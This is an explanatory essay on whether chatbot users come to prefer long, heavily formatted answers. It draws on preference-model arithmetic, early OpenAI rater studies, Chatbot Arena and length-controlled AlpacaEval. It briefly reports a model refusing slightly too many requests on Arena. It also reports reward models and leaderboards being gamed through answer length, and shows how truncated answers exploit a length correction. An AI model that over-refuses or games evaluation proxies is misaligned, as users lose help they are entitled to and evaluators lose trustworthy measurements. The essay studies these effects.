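# Do chatbot users acquire a taste for long, heavily formatted answers?

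## What an acquired taste would be, and what would show it

Chatbots such as ChatGPT often answer a short question with several hundred words, broken up by headings, bullet points and bold type. Companies train them partly on the judgements of people who compare two answers to the same question and pick the one they think is better. These people often prefer the longer answer and, less strongly, the more heavily formatted one. They may have had this preference before they used chatbots, or they may have acquired it by using them. If they acquired it, the training rewards chatbots for satisfying a taste that chatbots helped to form.

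Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) contains two answers to a question about how to sleep better. One, from an early language model, is a single plain sentence about keeping a regular bedtime, avoiding late caffeine, and making the bedroom quiet and dark. The other has a title, a stated goal, three numbered steps for tonight, three bulleted daily habits, a short rule for readers who want only the gist, and a closing suggestion to see a clinician if the trouble persists.

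Suppose a rater (anyone whose judgement of an answer a company or researcher records) picks the second answer. It contains more advice, since only it mentions morning light and the clinician. It is also longer and looks better organised. Style features are properties of an answer's form that a program can count, such as its length and the number of headers, list items, bold phrases or emoji. The click alone is not enough to tell whether the rater chose the answer for its extra advice or its style features.

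### From a choice to a trained model

Companies get these choices from paid annotators and from their own users. Lambert shows an early interface from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, in which a worker chats with the model and picks between two replies. ChatGPT has asked ordinary users to make similar choices, and the public website Arena (formerly Chatbot Arena) lets visitors vote for one of two answers or declare a tie. Anthropic's early project also recorded how strongly the worker preferred the winner, on an eight-point scale, but training used only which answer won. A slight preference for the longer answer therefore had the same effect on the model as a strong one.

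The arithmetic for turning wins and losses into scores is older than chatbots. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (2023) traces it to a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. The Bradley-Terry model gives each competitor a strength and derives the chance of winning from the difference:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B)

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns the gap x between two strengths into a probability. Equal strengths give 50%, a gap of 1 gives about 73%, and a gap of 2 gives about 88%. Adding ten to both strengths doesn't change the probability, because it depends only on the gap.

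A reward model applies the same formula to individual answers. It gives each answer to a question a single score, and training adjusts the model so that the answers raters chose score above the ones they rejected. *HPS* (2025), a paper on learning from ranked answers, gives the penalty for each recorded choice as −log sigmoid(score of chosen answer − score of rejected answer). The penalty is about 0.31 when the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and about 1.31 when it scores 1 point lower. The formula doesn't include the rater's reasons. If long answers win more often than their content accounts for, the reward model can lower its total penalty by scoring longer answers higher.

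Preference tuning then trains the chatbot to produce more of what raters chose, using either the reward model's scores or the recorded choices themselves. Lambert illustrates the effect with answers from two versions of Tülu 3, an openly released model, to the question of what reinforcement learning from human feedback is. The version trained only on example answers wrote four paragraphs of prose. The preference-tuned version gave similar information in numbered lists with bold lead-ins, followed by headed sections on applications and challenges. Its answer was also longer, even though its developers had used a length-controlled variant of preference tuning.

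*The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* lists several presumptions behind the method, including that people's choices between two answers can serve as a basis for human values. How far that holds for length and layout depends on why the rater chose one answer over the other.

### Why a rater might pick the longer answer

One possibility is a pre-existing taste, a preference that people hold before they use chatbots. Bullet lists are too recent for anyone to have inherited a liking for them, but readers may have learned to find them pleasant or useful in textbooks, slide decks and office memos. A taste learned that way still counts as pre-existing, because the distinction that evidence can help us draw is between preferences before and after chatbot use.

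Length may instead work as a quality cue, a visible property from which readers infer a quality that is harder to check. A rater who wants a thorough answer can't verify thoroughness in a minute, but can see at a glance that one answer is five times as long as another. Lambert says tuned models are wordy partly because longer answers can feel more thorough, helpful or trustworthy to people who judge quickly. A rater who uses length this way doesn't like length itself, and would stop preferring the longer answer on learning that the extra words were padding. The inference may even be sound, if longer answers usually cover more.

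The rating task itself can also produce a preference that the same person would not show in ordinary use. Someone who asks a chatbot about sleep has to read the answer to use it. A rater who skims two answers and picks one does only part of that reading, so a longer answer can look better to them while requiring almost no extra effort.

Putting two answers side by side also helps people judge features that are hard to judge alone, an effect psychologists have studied with consumer goods. Hsee, Loewenstein and colleagues (1999), in *Preference Reversals Between Joint and Separate Evaluations of Options*, describe an experiment with two second-hand music dictionaries, one with 20,000 entries and a torn cover, the other with 10,000 entries and in like-new condition. People who saw both offered more money for the bigger one. Among people who saw only one, those shown the intact dictionary offered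 more. Few buyers know whether 10,000 entries is a lot until they see a larger number, but they can tell that a torn cover is a flaw without a comparison. Hsee (1998) found the same reversal with crockery. People valued a set of 24 intact pieces more than a set with those same 24, seven more intact pieces and a few broken ones, but only when they judged each set alone.

An answer's word count, like a dictionary's number of entries, seems hard to judge without a comparison. Few users could say whether 350 words is long for a question about sleep, but they can easily see that it is fuller than a 30-word answer. Length should therefore influence users more in a side-by-side comparison than when they read a single answer, which is how most people meet a chatbot. Formatting should gain less from the comparison, because headings and bullets are obvious even without a plain answer beside them. These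 predictions extrapolate from research on dictionaries and crockery, and they don't show that the side-by-side choice is wrong. Sunstein (2018), in *On Preferring A to B, While Also Preferring B to A*, questions whether either way of judging is reliable, since people who judge an option alone tend to overlook features that are hard to assess. For example, buyers who see each dictionary alone and pay more for the one with fewer entries have arguably made a mistake.

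The instructions people are given also affect which answers they choose. *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of subjective personal questions that people put to chatbots, showed participants pairs of replies, one a model's usual reply and the other from a version retrained to act less like an oracle. Participants chose the retrained version 46% of the time under the default instructions and 53% of the time when told to judge with self-discovery in mind. The majority preference switched even though the pool of answers stayed the same. However, the shift is modest, the 53% figure only just clears the usual threshold for statistical significance, and the retraining did not target length or layout.

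An acquired taste is a preference that grows with exposure, which here means how much chatbot text of a given style a person has read. If users acquire this taste, someone who found the bulleted sleep plan fussy in 2023 might, after two years of reading such plans, find the single sentence curt.

Repeated reading could equally make a style less attractive, an effect called wear-out. There is experimental evidence of it for at least one feature of chatbots' manner, their warmth. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) made versions of an open model that ranged from cold and formal to warm and companionable. They randomly assigned about 2,000 British adults to one version each and had them talk to it every weekday for four weeks. In the first session, people rated the warm versions 11 points more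 engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had shrunk to 4 points, because the warm versions had lost some of their appeal and the cold ones had gained about as much.

Headings and bullets might not lose their appeal in this way. Kirk and colleagues also asked people how helpful they found the model. The warm versions were not rated more helpful overall, and no lead developed over the month. If readers value layout because it helps them find things, the helpfulness ratings may be the better guide, and they suggest its appeal would not change.

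### A definition precise enough to test

The Bradley-Terry formula leaves room for style. Split the difference in strength into a part due to content and a part due to length:

P(A beats B) = sigmoid(content gap + w × length gap)

The content gap is how much better the rater finds the substance of A than that of the other answer. The length weight, w, is how much the verdict changes with an answer's length when its other measured properties stay constant. Headers, list items and bold phrases can each have their own weight, and adding terms for these to a leaderboard's regression is called style control.

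A person has acquired a taste for long answers if w rises with their past exposure to them while the content of the answers and the rating task stay the same. Under wear-out, w falls with exposure. If the person already had the taste, w is above zero before any exposure, but it would also be above zero if they had learned at school to treat length as a sign of quality.

As an example with invented numbers, say w is 0.2 per hundred words. If two answers have equal content but one is 300 words longer, the rater picks the longer one with probability sigmoid(0.6), or about 65%. If a year of daily chatbot use doubled w, that probability would rise to about 77%.

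Chatbots improved while people were getting used to them, so a user who now picks long answers more often may simply have noticed that long answers got better. The definition holds content fixed to rule out this explanation.

Hsee and colleagues describe another experiment that shows why researchers need to hold the task fixed. Students priced two CD players, one with lower sound distortion and one that held more discs. They priced the better-sounding player higher when they saw both, but lower when they saw only one. The reversal disappeared when the experimenter told them the range of distortion figures on the market, because they could then judge a figure on its own. A heavy chatbot user has seen hundreds of answers, and so knows the range of lengths. If researchers ask for ratings of single answers, length may affect that user's scores more than a newcomer's, even if neither person's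 tastes have changed.

The regression measures every weight relative to the randomness in a rater's choices. A rater who becomes less erratic with practice will therefore show larger weights on both length and content, even if their taste hasn't changed. A rise in w is good evidence of a changed taste only if it grows faster than the rater's sensitivity to content, measured for example by how reliably they reject an answer with a known error.

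### Taste or skill

Economists have long argued over how past use breeds later preference. Alfred Marshall remarked that hearing good music tends to strengthen the taste for it. Stigler and Becker (1977), in *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*, accepted the observation and denied that any taste had changed. In their account people do not consume music directly. They produce "music appreciation" (M) from listening time (t) and a stock of skill (S):

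M = M(t, S)

A listener gains more appreciation by spending more time or having more skill, and each hour yields more when skill is greater. Skill builds up from past appreciation and education. Stigler and Becker call the general form of this stock "consumption capital". As it grows, a unit of appreciation takes the listener less time, so the listener consumes more of it, even though their underlying preferences stay the same.

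The idea also applies to formatted text. A regular chatbot user learns to jump between headings, skip the opening restatement of the question and read the last line first. A page that takes a newcomer two minutes might take this user thirty seconds, and the user would then choose the long answer more often because it had become quicker to read. This is an acquired taste by the definition above, since w rises with exposure. Stigler and Becker would call it a skill, though they concede that their thesis of stable tastes cannot be proved directly and defend it as the more productive assumption. Users' choices alone cannot show which description is right. Reading times would help a little, because the skill account, unlike a mere liking for how formatting looks, implies that experienced users find what they need in a formatted answer faster than newcomers do.

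Psychologists offer a simpler mechanism, mere exposure, in which people come to like many things just by encountering them repeatedly. For images and other visual material, though, liking tends to rise with repetition and then fall.

Stigler and Becker also describe a harmful case, with heroin as the example. Past consumption erodes the stock of capital, so each dose produces less euphoria, and the user may take more of the drug while enjoying it less. So rising use does not demonstrate rising enjoyment. Kirk and colleagues saw a mild version of this. Participants found the warm chatbots less engaging over time but reported more sadness each week when the conversations ended. A study that counts how often people return to a chatbot, or how much of its text they read, could therefore find growth while a study of how much they like it finds decline.

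### Five tests

People who have never used a chatbot give the most direct view of pre-existing taste, but they are becoming scarce. In the sample that *PRISM-X* (2026) followed, their share fell from 19.4% in November 2023 to 2.1% in September 2025. They also stop being newcomers as they work through a batch of answers. How repetitive labelling shifts labellers' preferences is an open question, according to Lambert.

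A comparison of heavy and light users is easy to run but hard to interpret, because people who already like long, structured answers may use chatbots more for that reason. Personalisation adds to the problem. In *The User-In-Context Framework*, Fabes, Martin and Costanzo (2026) point out that a chatbot with memory adapts to its user, so the system someone uses in their five-hundredth exchange is meaningfully different from the one in their tenth. Heavy users have therefore partly shaped the answers they see. The paper has no data on length or format, but the problem applies to any study that groups people by how much they use chatbots.

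Returning to the same people years later rules out fixed differences between people as an explanation for any change. *PRISM-X* did this while daily use in its sample rose from 5.3% to 32.3%, and 92% of participants agreed that the preferences they had written down in 2023 still held. But these are stated preferences, and a person can sincerely endorse an old statement while the weight they give to length gradually changes.

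Researchers can separate the effect of style from that of substance by asking people to choose between two answers with identical content, one plain and one formatted or padded. These choices alone wouldn't show when a preference arose. To learn that, researchers would have to give the same pairs to people with different amounts of exposure to chatbots.

Randomly assigning exposure avoids most of these problems. Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used this method to study a different preference in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*. In two of their experiments, people said whether they would rather discuss a recent emotional experience with an AI or with another participant, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. After talking for five minutes, everyone chose a partner for the future. Of those who had talked to the AI, 70.1% chose an AI, compared with 45.5% of those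 who had talked to a person. The difference appeared regardless of which partner they had first wanted.

Shi and colleagues acknowledge that a choice made straight after a conversation may reflect how recent the conversation was. In their 28-day trial with OpenAI, preferences moved towards AI only when the conversations turned personal. Participants in the short experiments also rated the AI as more supportive than they had expected, so part of the effect may come from correcting a belief about quality rather than acquiring a taste. A similar trial of answer length would give some users long, formatted answers and others short, plain ones for several weeks, then have both groups judge the same pairs of answers, with enough time to read them.

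Several of the explanations can be true of one rater at once. Taken singly, they predict the following about the preference for longer, more formatted answers:

| Test | Pre-existing taste | Quality cue | Rating task | Acquired taste | Wear-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who have never used a chatbot | Already present | Present if other reading taught them that length signals care | Present when they skim two answers side by side | Little or none | Stronger than among users |
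| Heavy against light users | No difference | No difference, unless use has changed what length signals to them | No difference on the same task | Stronger in heavy users | Weaker in heavy users |
| The same people years apart | No change | Changes only if length has become a better or worse guide | No change on the same task | Rises as their use rises | Falls as their use rises |
| Pairs with identical content | Remains | Fades once raters notice that the content matches | Fades when raters must read and use the answers | Remains, and is stronger in heavy users | Weaker in heavy users |
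| Randomly assigned exposure | Groups stay alike | Groups stay alike, unless one learns that length means padding or substance | Groups stay alike | Grows in the group that reads long answers | Shrinks in the group that reads long answers |

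## What readers and raters rewarded before chatbots were common

People who judged writing before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 had read little or no chatbot text, so older research can show whether they already favoured long or formatted writing. Some of this research comes from psychologists who studied persuasion and from people who tested web pages or analysed online reviews. The rest comes from OpenAI teams that paid people to compare texts written by language models.

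### When the number of arguments persuades

Petty and Cacioppo (1984) tested when the number of arguments in a message sways people and when the quality of those arguments does. They varied both, along with participants' involvement, or how much the topic mattered to them personally. *Access to attitude-relevant information in memory as a determinant of persuasion* (Wood, Kallgren and Priesler, 1985) reports that participants who seemed to be following rules of thumb agreed more with a message containing nine arguments than with one containing three. According to *Argument quality and persuasion in the Elaboration Likelihood Model*, by Hustinx, van Enschot and Hoeken, argument quality in Petty and Cacioppo's research influenced the attitudes of highly involved participants but not those of less involved ones.

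Petty and Cacioppo explain this pattern with the elaboration likelihood model. People who are willing and able to think about a message weigh its arguments. Those who don't care about the subject or can't follow it rely on surface features. Simply Psychology's *Elaboration Likelihood Model* lists the number of arguments as one such feature, along with the speaker's looks and the audience's mood. A message's length is obvious at once, but Wood and colleagues add that a reader often has to assess the message carefully to notice that its arguments are weak.

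Raters here are using length as a cue for quality. According to the theory, length should most influence raters who have no stake in the question or lack the knowledge to check the answer. For example, someone about to file a tax return has more reason to check which of two explanations of a tax rule is right than someone the rule will never affect.

Agreeing with a message isn't the same as preferring it to another, and nine arguments contain more reasons than three as well as more words. Hustinx and colleagues also object that Petty and Cacioppo's notion of argument quality mixes how desirable a policy's effects would be with how likely they are. This objection complicates the result for argument quality but not the result for the number of arguments.

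### Short and scannable web pages

Web research, by contrast, favors shorter text. In *Concise, SCANNABLE, and Objective* (1997), Morkes and Nielsen compared five writing styles on a sample website. The control version used the promotional tone common on the web at the time. Measured usability was 58% higher when the text was concise, 47% higher when it was easy to scan, 27% higher when its tone was objective instead of promotional, and 124% higher with all three changes.

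The three separate gains add up to 132%, so the combined version kept nearly all of them. Cutting words and adding layout therefore seem to help in different ways. If headings only helped readers get through long text, they should have helped much less once the text was short. The comparison is rough because the combined version also changed the tone, and Morkes and Nielsen tested no version that was only concise and scannable.

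*How Users Read on the Web* (Nielsen, 1997) recommends concise, scannable text with highlighted keywords, meaningful sub-headings, bulleted lists and one idea per paragraph. Nielsen wanted text to be scannable because 79% of the people in his and Morkes's tests always scanned a new page, while only 16% read word by word. A chatbot answer with bold phrases, headings and bullets follows much of this advice, but an answer of several hundred words to a short question is not concise.

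The versions differed in content as well as style, so the 124% gain doesn't measure the effect of style alone. *Writing for the Web*, a guide from Southern Illinois University Edwardsville, reproduces some of the sample texts, which describe tourist attractions in Nebraska. The objective version names six places and gives visitor numbers for each, from 355,000 at Fort Robinson State Park to 28,446 at Buffalo Bill Ranch. The combined version names the same six places but omits the numbers, which a journalist would miss, though a tourist choosing where to go might not.

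Usability also differs from preference, since people choosing between two pages may not pick the one that is easier to use. If the Nebraska texts were side by side, some raters might well choose the one with visitor numbers because it visibly contains more, which is also why Hsee's buyers paid more for the larger dictionary when they saw both. Still, the web study shows that headings and lists were useful to readers 25 years before ChatGPT, so a user who likes them in a chatbot's answer may have liked them before using chatbots.

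### Longer reviews and longer answers

Online shoppers seem to value length more than the web study suggests. In *What Makes a Helpful Review?*, Mudambi and Schuff (2010) analysed 1,587 Amazon reviews of six products. They found that greater length, their measure of "review depth", made reviews more helpful in readers' eyes. The effect was larger for search goods, whose qualities buyers can learn before the purchase, than for experience goods such as music albums, which people have to try. A printer is a search good if the buyer mainly cares about its speed.

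This difference would make sense if length mattered because longer reviews gave shoppers more information. An extra paragraph can convey a printer's specifications more easily than what it is like to hear an album. If shoppers simply liked long reviews, the type of product would probably matter less.

However, *Revisiting Review Depth in Search for Helpful Online Reviews* (Dorwat, Namvar and Akhlaghpour, 2023) analysed a much larger sample of 568,454 Amazon reviews and found no reliable effect of product type on the link between length and helpfulness. The link did vary with how readable a review was and whether it argued both sides, which also counts against the idea that readers simply liked length.

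Neither analysis can show that length itself earned the votes. People who write long reviews may know more about the product or put more effort into writing. A review also has to attract votes before researchers can count them, and what makes people vote may differ from what makes a review useful.

On question-and-answer sites, longer answers also tended to get more votes. In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) used 100,000 pairs of answers to technical questions on Stack Exchange, where users vote for answers they find useful. The longer answer had more upvotes in 59.6% of the pairs. The dataset dates from 2023, so a few of the votes may have come after ChatGPT's release, but the site had by then been collecting votes for more than a decade.

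### Paid raters and Reddit summaries

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They recruited raters through Upwork, a freelancing website, and two labelling companies, Scale and Lionbridge. Of the 21 raters who answered an optional survey, 45% were American, 30% were Filipino, and about 85% had at least an undergraduate degree. OpenAI paid the raters by the hour. The researchers trained them, discussed hard cases with them in a shared chat room, and dismissed those who performed worst.

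These raters first read the two summaries without the original post and wrote down what each seemed to mean, which revealed ambiguities that reading the post would have hidden. They then rated on a nine-point scale how confident they were that one summary was better than the other. The instructions listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance. Capturing the essence of the post came first, and being short and to the point came fifth.

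Stiennon and colleagues asked for summaries of fewer than 48 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), or about 35 English words. Within that limit, their feedback-trained models learned to write longer summaries than Reddit users had written for their own posts. Raters preferred the largest model's summaries to the Reddit users' about 70% of the time.

To see how much of this came from length, the researchers fitted a version of the Bradley-Terry model with one extra term:

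P(A beats B) = sigmoid(strength of A − strength of B + w × log(length of A / length of B))

The analysis estimates a separate strength for each model and for the human writers as a group. Setting the logarithm of the length ratio to zero then gives an estimate of how often one would be preferred to another if their summaries were equally long. With this adjustment, the preference for the feedback-trained models over the human writers fell by about 5 percentage points, leaving the largest model at about 65%. Length also accounted for about a third of that model's lead over a model of the same size that had only learned to imitate human summaries.

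An increase from 65% to 70% is a shift of about 0.23 on the Bradley-Terry scale, enough for the longer of two otherwise evenly matched summaries to win 56% of the time. This effect is modest, and part of it probably comes from content, because a few more words in such a short summary often add a missing fact. Raters scored the feedback-trained models higher than the imitation models on every quality they assessed, especially coverage, meaning how much of the post's important information a summary included.

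Stiennon and colleagues also looked at pairs in which both summaries came from the same model, so that one model being better than another could not affect the result. Raters chose the longer summary in 54% to 57% of these pairs, depending on the model. For the two models trained only by imitation, two raters agreed about 70% of the time, so they shared criteria other than length. The researchers themselves chose the longer summary 55.5% of the time, but they judged too few pairs to distinguish this from chance.

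### Cutting words and adding them

An editing exercise by Stiennon and colleagues came closer to separating length from quality. Raters improved existing summaries, then different raters chose between the original and edited versions without knowing which was which. They usually preferred the edited version even when it was shorter than the original (76.2% of the time), though they preferred it more often when it was longer (88.6%).

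The previous section's formula, which splits a verdict into content and length, gives a rough estimate of each effect. Suppose that additions and cuts improved the content equally, and that length helped the additions as much as it hurt the cuts. The two percentages correspond to 2.05 and 1.16 on the Bradley-Terry scale. Content would then contribute about 1.6 and length about 0.44 in either direction, so content would have mattered nearly four times as much as length. But the first assumption is doubtful. Editors may have added important facts and cut only minor clutter, in which case the calculation overstates the effect of length.

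Raters favoured length more strongly when scoring the project's news summaries. On a seven-point scale, they gave an average of 5.54 to the short "highlights" that news sites had published with their articles and 6.23 to the first three sentences of each article, which were about 50% longer. Stiennon and colleagues estimated that the opening sentences would have scored 5.68 at the same length as the highlights, so length could account for about four-fifths of the gap.

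The researchers then checked whether the raters had been careless. Among 143 comparisons, they found 20 in which raters had scored the opening sentences at least three points higher than the highlights. The highlights omitted a key point in 13 of these and included information missing from the article in 10. The raters had sensible reasons for their choices, and a regression on length cannot separate those reasons from the effect of word count.

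Extra length also seemed to matter less as summaries grew. Among systems whose news summaries averaged 175 characters or fewer, an extra 100 characters was associated with a gain of 0.3 to 1.28 points. Among systems and human sources that averaged 300 or more, the gain was 0.14 to 0.37. The systems differed in other ways, so this comparison doesn't cleanly measure diminishing returns, but it is a reason not to assume that people who prefer 50 words to 30 would also prefer 600 to 300.

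Stiennon and colleagues checked their raters for "labeler drift", a gradual shift in the criteria people use as they do more of the task. In most batches they included comparisons between human summaries and those of an imitation model, and the share of raters who preferred one to the other stayed about the same over the project. This is mild evidence that reading model-written text does not quickly change people's taste. It is weak evidence about length, because if the two kinds of summary were about equally long, raters could start to care more about length without choosing differently.

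### The WebGPT comparisons

OpenAI's WebGPT model searched the web and wrote answers with references. Its answers were longer than the Reddit summaries and closer to what people now ask of chatbots. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (*WebGPT*, 2021) collected about 21,500 comparisons of answers, nearly all to questions from "Explain Like I'm Five", a Reddit forum for simple explanations. They hired 56 contractors, most with a degree, and paid them by the hour. Comparisons took about ten minutes on average.

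Under the full procedure, a contractor rated the trustworthiness of each answer's references, marked whether each claim had support, and compared the answers on several criteria before giving an overall verdict. For most of the project, contractors had to complete every step in only a tenth of the tasks and could otherwise skip to the verdict. The instructions ranked unsupported claims first, whether the answer addressed the core question second, and additional helpful information third. Irrelevant information came last except in extreme cases.

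This order gives a longer answer some advantage, because a contractor who followed the instructions would credit a useful extra paragraph before penalising a pointless one. Singhal and colleagues found that contractors preferred the longer answer in 55.7% of these comparisons. Some of that preference may come from the instructions. It also reflects the judgement of very few people, since five contractors supplied about half of the project's data.

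A reward model trained on choices that slightly favor longer answers can favor them strongly. Singhal and colleagues trained one on the WebGPT comparisons and had it score sets of eight answers to the same question. Its scores had a correlation of 0.72 with length, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relation. It matched the contractors' choices 61.5% of the time. When the researchers balanced the training data so that the longer answer won half the time at every difference in length, accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. They suggest that most comparisons are hard for reward models, which rely on a small set of easy ones in which the longer answer wins.

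Stiennon and colleagues saw the same tendency in their editing exercise. When an edit improved a summary and made it shorter, their largest reward model preferred the edited version only about two-thirds of the time (the paper gives both 62.6% and 66.0%), compared with about 76% for people. Training on such models lengthens answers, so a chatbot's long answers are poor evidence that its original raters strongly preferred length.

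The early comparisons all tend toward the same result, but their texts are much shorter than many chatbot answers. The word counts below are approximate conversions from tokens or characters.

| What people judged | Typical length | How often the longer text won | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, both from the same model | Up to 35 words | 54% to 57% | Stiennon and colleagues |
| News summaries, both from the same model | 50 words | 62% | Stiennon and colleagues |
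| WebGPT answers | 125 words | 56% | Singhal and colleagues |
| Stack Exchange answers, by upvotes | 175 words | 60% | Singhal and colleagues |

### Why length and layout need separate weights

The early feedback projects offer little evidence about layout. A 35-word summary has no room for headings, and the randomly chosen WebGPT answer printed in Nakano and colleagues' paper is a single paragraph with reference numbers. The closest thing to a test of lists comes from the news highlights, which journalists originally wrote as bullet points. Stiennon and colleagues feared that raters would mark the highlights down because the sentences did not flow smoothly, so they told raters to put less weight on flow.

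Most of the older evidence on layout comes from usability research, in which both scannable text and short text did well. A reader in 1997 could have liked headings and disliked length. Given a choice between a 400-word answer with headings and a 150-word block of prose, that reader might have chosen the longer answer for its headings, despite the extra words. A researcher who counted only words would have recorded a preference for length.

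Differences in the readers' incentives and in the texts may help explain why the web study and the rater studies had different results. Visitors to a website spend their own time on every extra sentence, while OpenAI's raters were paid by the hour and had little reason to mind a longer answer. Morkes and Nielsen were also shortening a website whose control version had a promotional tone, whereas longer summaries often added facts. People who want information and dislike padding could have produced both sets of results without caring about length itself.

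### What a starting level leaves open

People evidently favoured longer text even without exposure to chatbots. The raters in the OpenAI projects had read plenty of model-written text by the end of their contracts, but it was mostly brief and plain. The Amazon and Stack Exchange voters favoured longer text without even that exposure. This rules out the simplest acquired-taste explanation, in which newcomers are indifferent to length and the preference comes entirely from using chatbots.

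It doesn't rule out a taste that grows from a positive starting point. In its simplest form, the length weight can be written as

w = w₀ + g × exposure

where w₀ is the weight before any chatbot use and g is how much each unit of exposure adds or, under wear-out, takes away. The early studies bear on w₀. Suppose, with invented numbers, that two people both start with a weight of 0.1 per hundred words. After two years of daily use, one is still at 0.1 and the other has reached 0.3. Given two equally good answers, one 300 words longer, the first person picks the longer one 57% of the time and the second 71%. Before they used chatbots, no study could have told them apart.

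The share of wins for longer answers depends on how much longer they are. With a fixed weight of 0.2 per hundred words and equally good content, an answer with 20 extra words wins 51% of the time and one with 300 extra words wins 65%. If chatbots' answers began to differ more in length, longer answers could win more often without any change in people's tastes, so g can't be estimated just by comparing the percentages in the table with those from more recent chatbot comparisons.

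The raters and their task also changed. Visitors who vote on a public website have had no training from researchers and may have no stake in the questions they ask. Under Petty and Cacioppo's theory, such voters should rely more on visible quantity, such as length, than a contractor who spends ten minutes checking claims. If they favor length more than earlier raters did, less careful reading alone could explain it, without any effect of exposure to chatbots.

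Researchers could still run a better test, because Stiennon and colleagues published their 64,832 comparisons of Reddit summaries. They could give the same pairs of summaries, with the original instructions and training, to people who now use chatbots every day and to people who rarely do. If the daily users chose the longer summary more often than both the light users and the original raters, and were no better at rejecting inaccurate summaries, that would be evidence of an acquired taste. Daily users might still differ from the others in ways unrelated to chatbot exposure, and the experiment could test only length, not formatting.

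## Chatbot Arena and the first style-controlled ranking, 2023 to 2024

In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT's release, the research group LMSYS opened Chatbot Arena, a free website where anyone can compare two chatbots. Voters chose between answers long enough to contain headings and lists, unlike OpenAI's Reddit summaries. In August 2024, LMSYS estimated from the votes how much weight voters gave to length and to each of three kinds of formatting.

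### How the site collects votes

On Chatbot Arena, a visitor types any question and gets answers from two unnamed models side by side. The visitor can vote for either answer, declare a tie, say that both are bad, or keep chatting until one model seems better. The names appear only after the vote. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) also describes a filter that removes conversations containing words such as "Claude" or "OpenAI", which could reveal a model's identity. By January 2024 the site had collected about 240,000 votes from 90,000 people, and Chiang and colleagues later reported more than 1.5 million votes. Answers in the January data averaged 269 tokens, or about 200 words, compared with 79 tokens in Anthropic's early feedback data.

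Unlike OpenAI's contractors, Arena's visitors get no instructions about which qualities matter most. To check the visitors' votes, Chiang and colleagues asked Berkeley graduate students to judge a sample of the same answers blind. The students looked up facts with a search engine and spent three to five minutes on each pair. They agreed with the visitors 73% to 83% of the time, and with each other 79% to 90%.

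GPT-4-Turbo faced a weaker model in every pair in this sample. The students picked it over Llama 2 13B, a small open model from Meta, in 87% to 89% of pairs, while the voters did so in 81%. Chiang and colleagues attribute most of the extra disagreement to voters who made mistakes or overlooked factual errors. Voters who miss an error may choose by length or layout instead, though the check didn't test for either.

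Arena rates each model by its Bradley-Terry strength, reported on a scale like the one used for chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means odds of ten to one. A model's rank is one plus the number of models better than it by more than the statistical uncertainty, so several models can share a rank.

### Why voters' taste came under suspicion

In April 2024 Meta released Llama 3, and its 70-billion-parameter version soon matched the best commercial models on Arena's English leaderboard. LMSYS's *What's up with Llama 3?* (2024) examined why and found that Llama 3 did well on open-ended requests such as brainstorming and worse on mathematics and translation. As prompts became harder, its win rate against the top models fell from the high 50s to the low 40s.

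LMSYS also compared the tone of the answers. It counted answers with an exclamation mark as excited, and had another language model score how positive, friendly and conversational each answer was. Llama 3 usually scored higher than its opponents on all four traits. The traits were slightly more common in the battles it won than in those it lost, with the smallest differences in friendliness and positivity. The analysis did not cover length or markdown, the plain-text marks that a chat window displays as headers, lists and bold text.

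GPT-4o-mini, a small, cheap model that OpenAI released in July 2024, drew the most attention. Early votes put it near the top of the leaderboard. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* argues that nobody would expect such a model near the top three in a ranking of peak ability. It reports that in some battles between GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o-mini favoured lists and line breaks, while Claude refused slightly too many requests.

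Those two observations imply different things about voters' taste. A voter who prefers a list to a paragraph with the same information is responding to style, while one who votes against a refusal wants an answer, and would probably have voted the same way in 2019, before ChatGPT. *Interconnects* also suggests that many of the prompts may have been too easy to separate the best models from those just below them. If both answers to an easy question are correct, voters may have only style to judge by.

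### Length-controlled AlpacaEval

A few months earlier, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) had addressed a similar problem in an automated ranking. In AlpacaEval, GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers to 805 fixed instructions with those of a baseline model, which is also GPT-4 Turbo. The paper showed how much the judge favoured length by prompting the baseline model to write less or more. The baseline won 22.9% of comparisons with its own ordinary answers when told to be concise, and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible.

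Their correction is a regression in the style of the Bradley-Terry model:

P(model beats baseline) = sigmoid(model gap + φ × tanh(length gap / its standard deviation) + instruction term)

Here φ is the length weight, and the instruction term accounts for some tasks being harder for one model than for the other. The tanh function flattens out, so going from 100 extra words to 200 matters more than going from 1,000 to 1,100. After fitting the formula, Dubois and colleagues set the length gap to zero and recalculated each win rate. The concise version's win rate rose to 41.9% and the detailed version's fell to 51.6%. The concise answers still lost more often than they won, perhaps because they omitted something useful.

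AlpacaEval's creators originally didn't correct for length and style because human raters in their data showed biases similar to the judge's. Once developers were competing on the leaderboard, they could exploit the judge's biases in ways that Dubois and colleagues think would probably not work on people. The researchers don't treat Arena's voters as neutral either, and say that internet users may focus on surface features instead of qualities that are harder to check, such as factual accuracy.

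Length control raised the correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking and Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. Arena did not yet correct for style, so its ranking still included whatever weight voters gave to length. The closer match suggests that length affected voters' choices less than it affected GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. The evidence is thin, because it comes from 38 models and the improvement falls just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07).

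Dubois and colleagues also found a way to exploit their own length correction. They took a set of GPT-4's answers and cut nearly all of them to a few characters, leaving intact only those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The altered set won 3.7% of comparisons under the ordinary scoring and 25.9% after length control. The regression attributed the truncated answers' losses to their length, when they lost because they had almost no content. An extra penalty on large length weights reduced the length-controlled figure to 12.2%. The same error can occur, to a lesser degree, with ordinary answers whenever the shorter answer is also the worse one.

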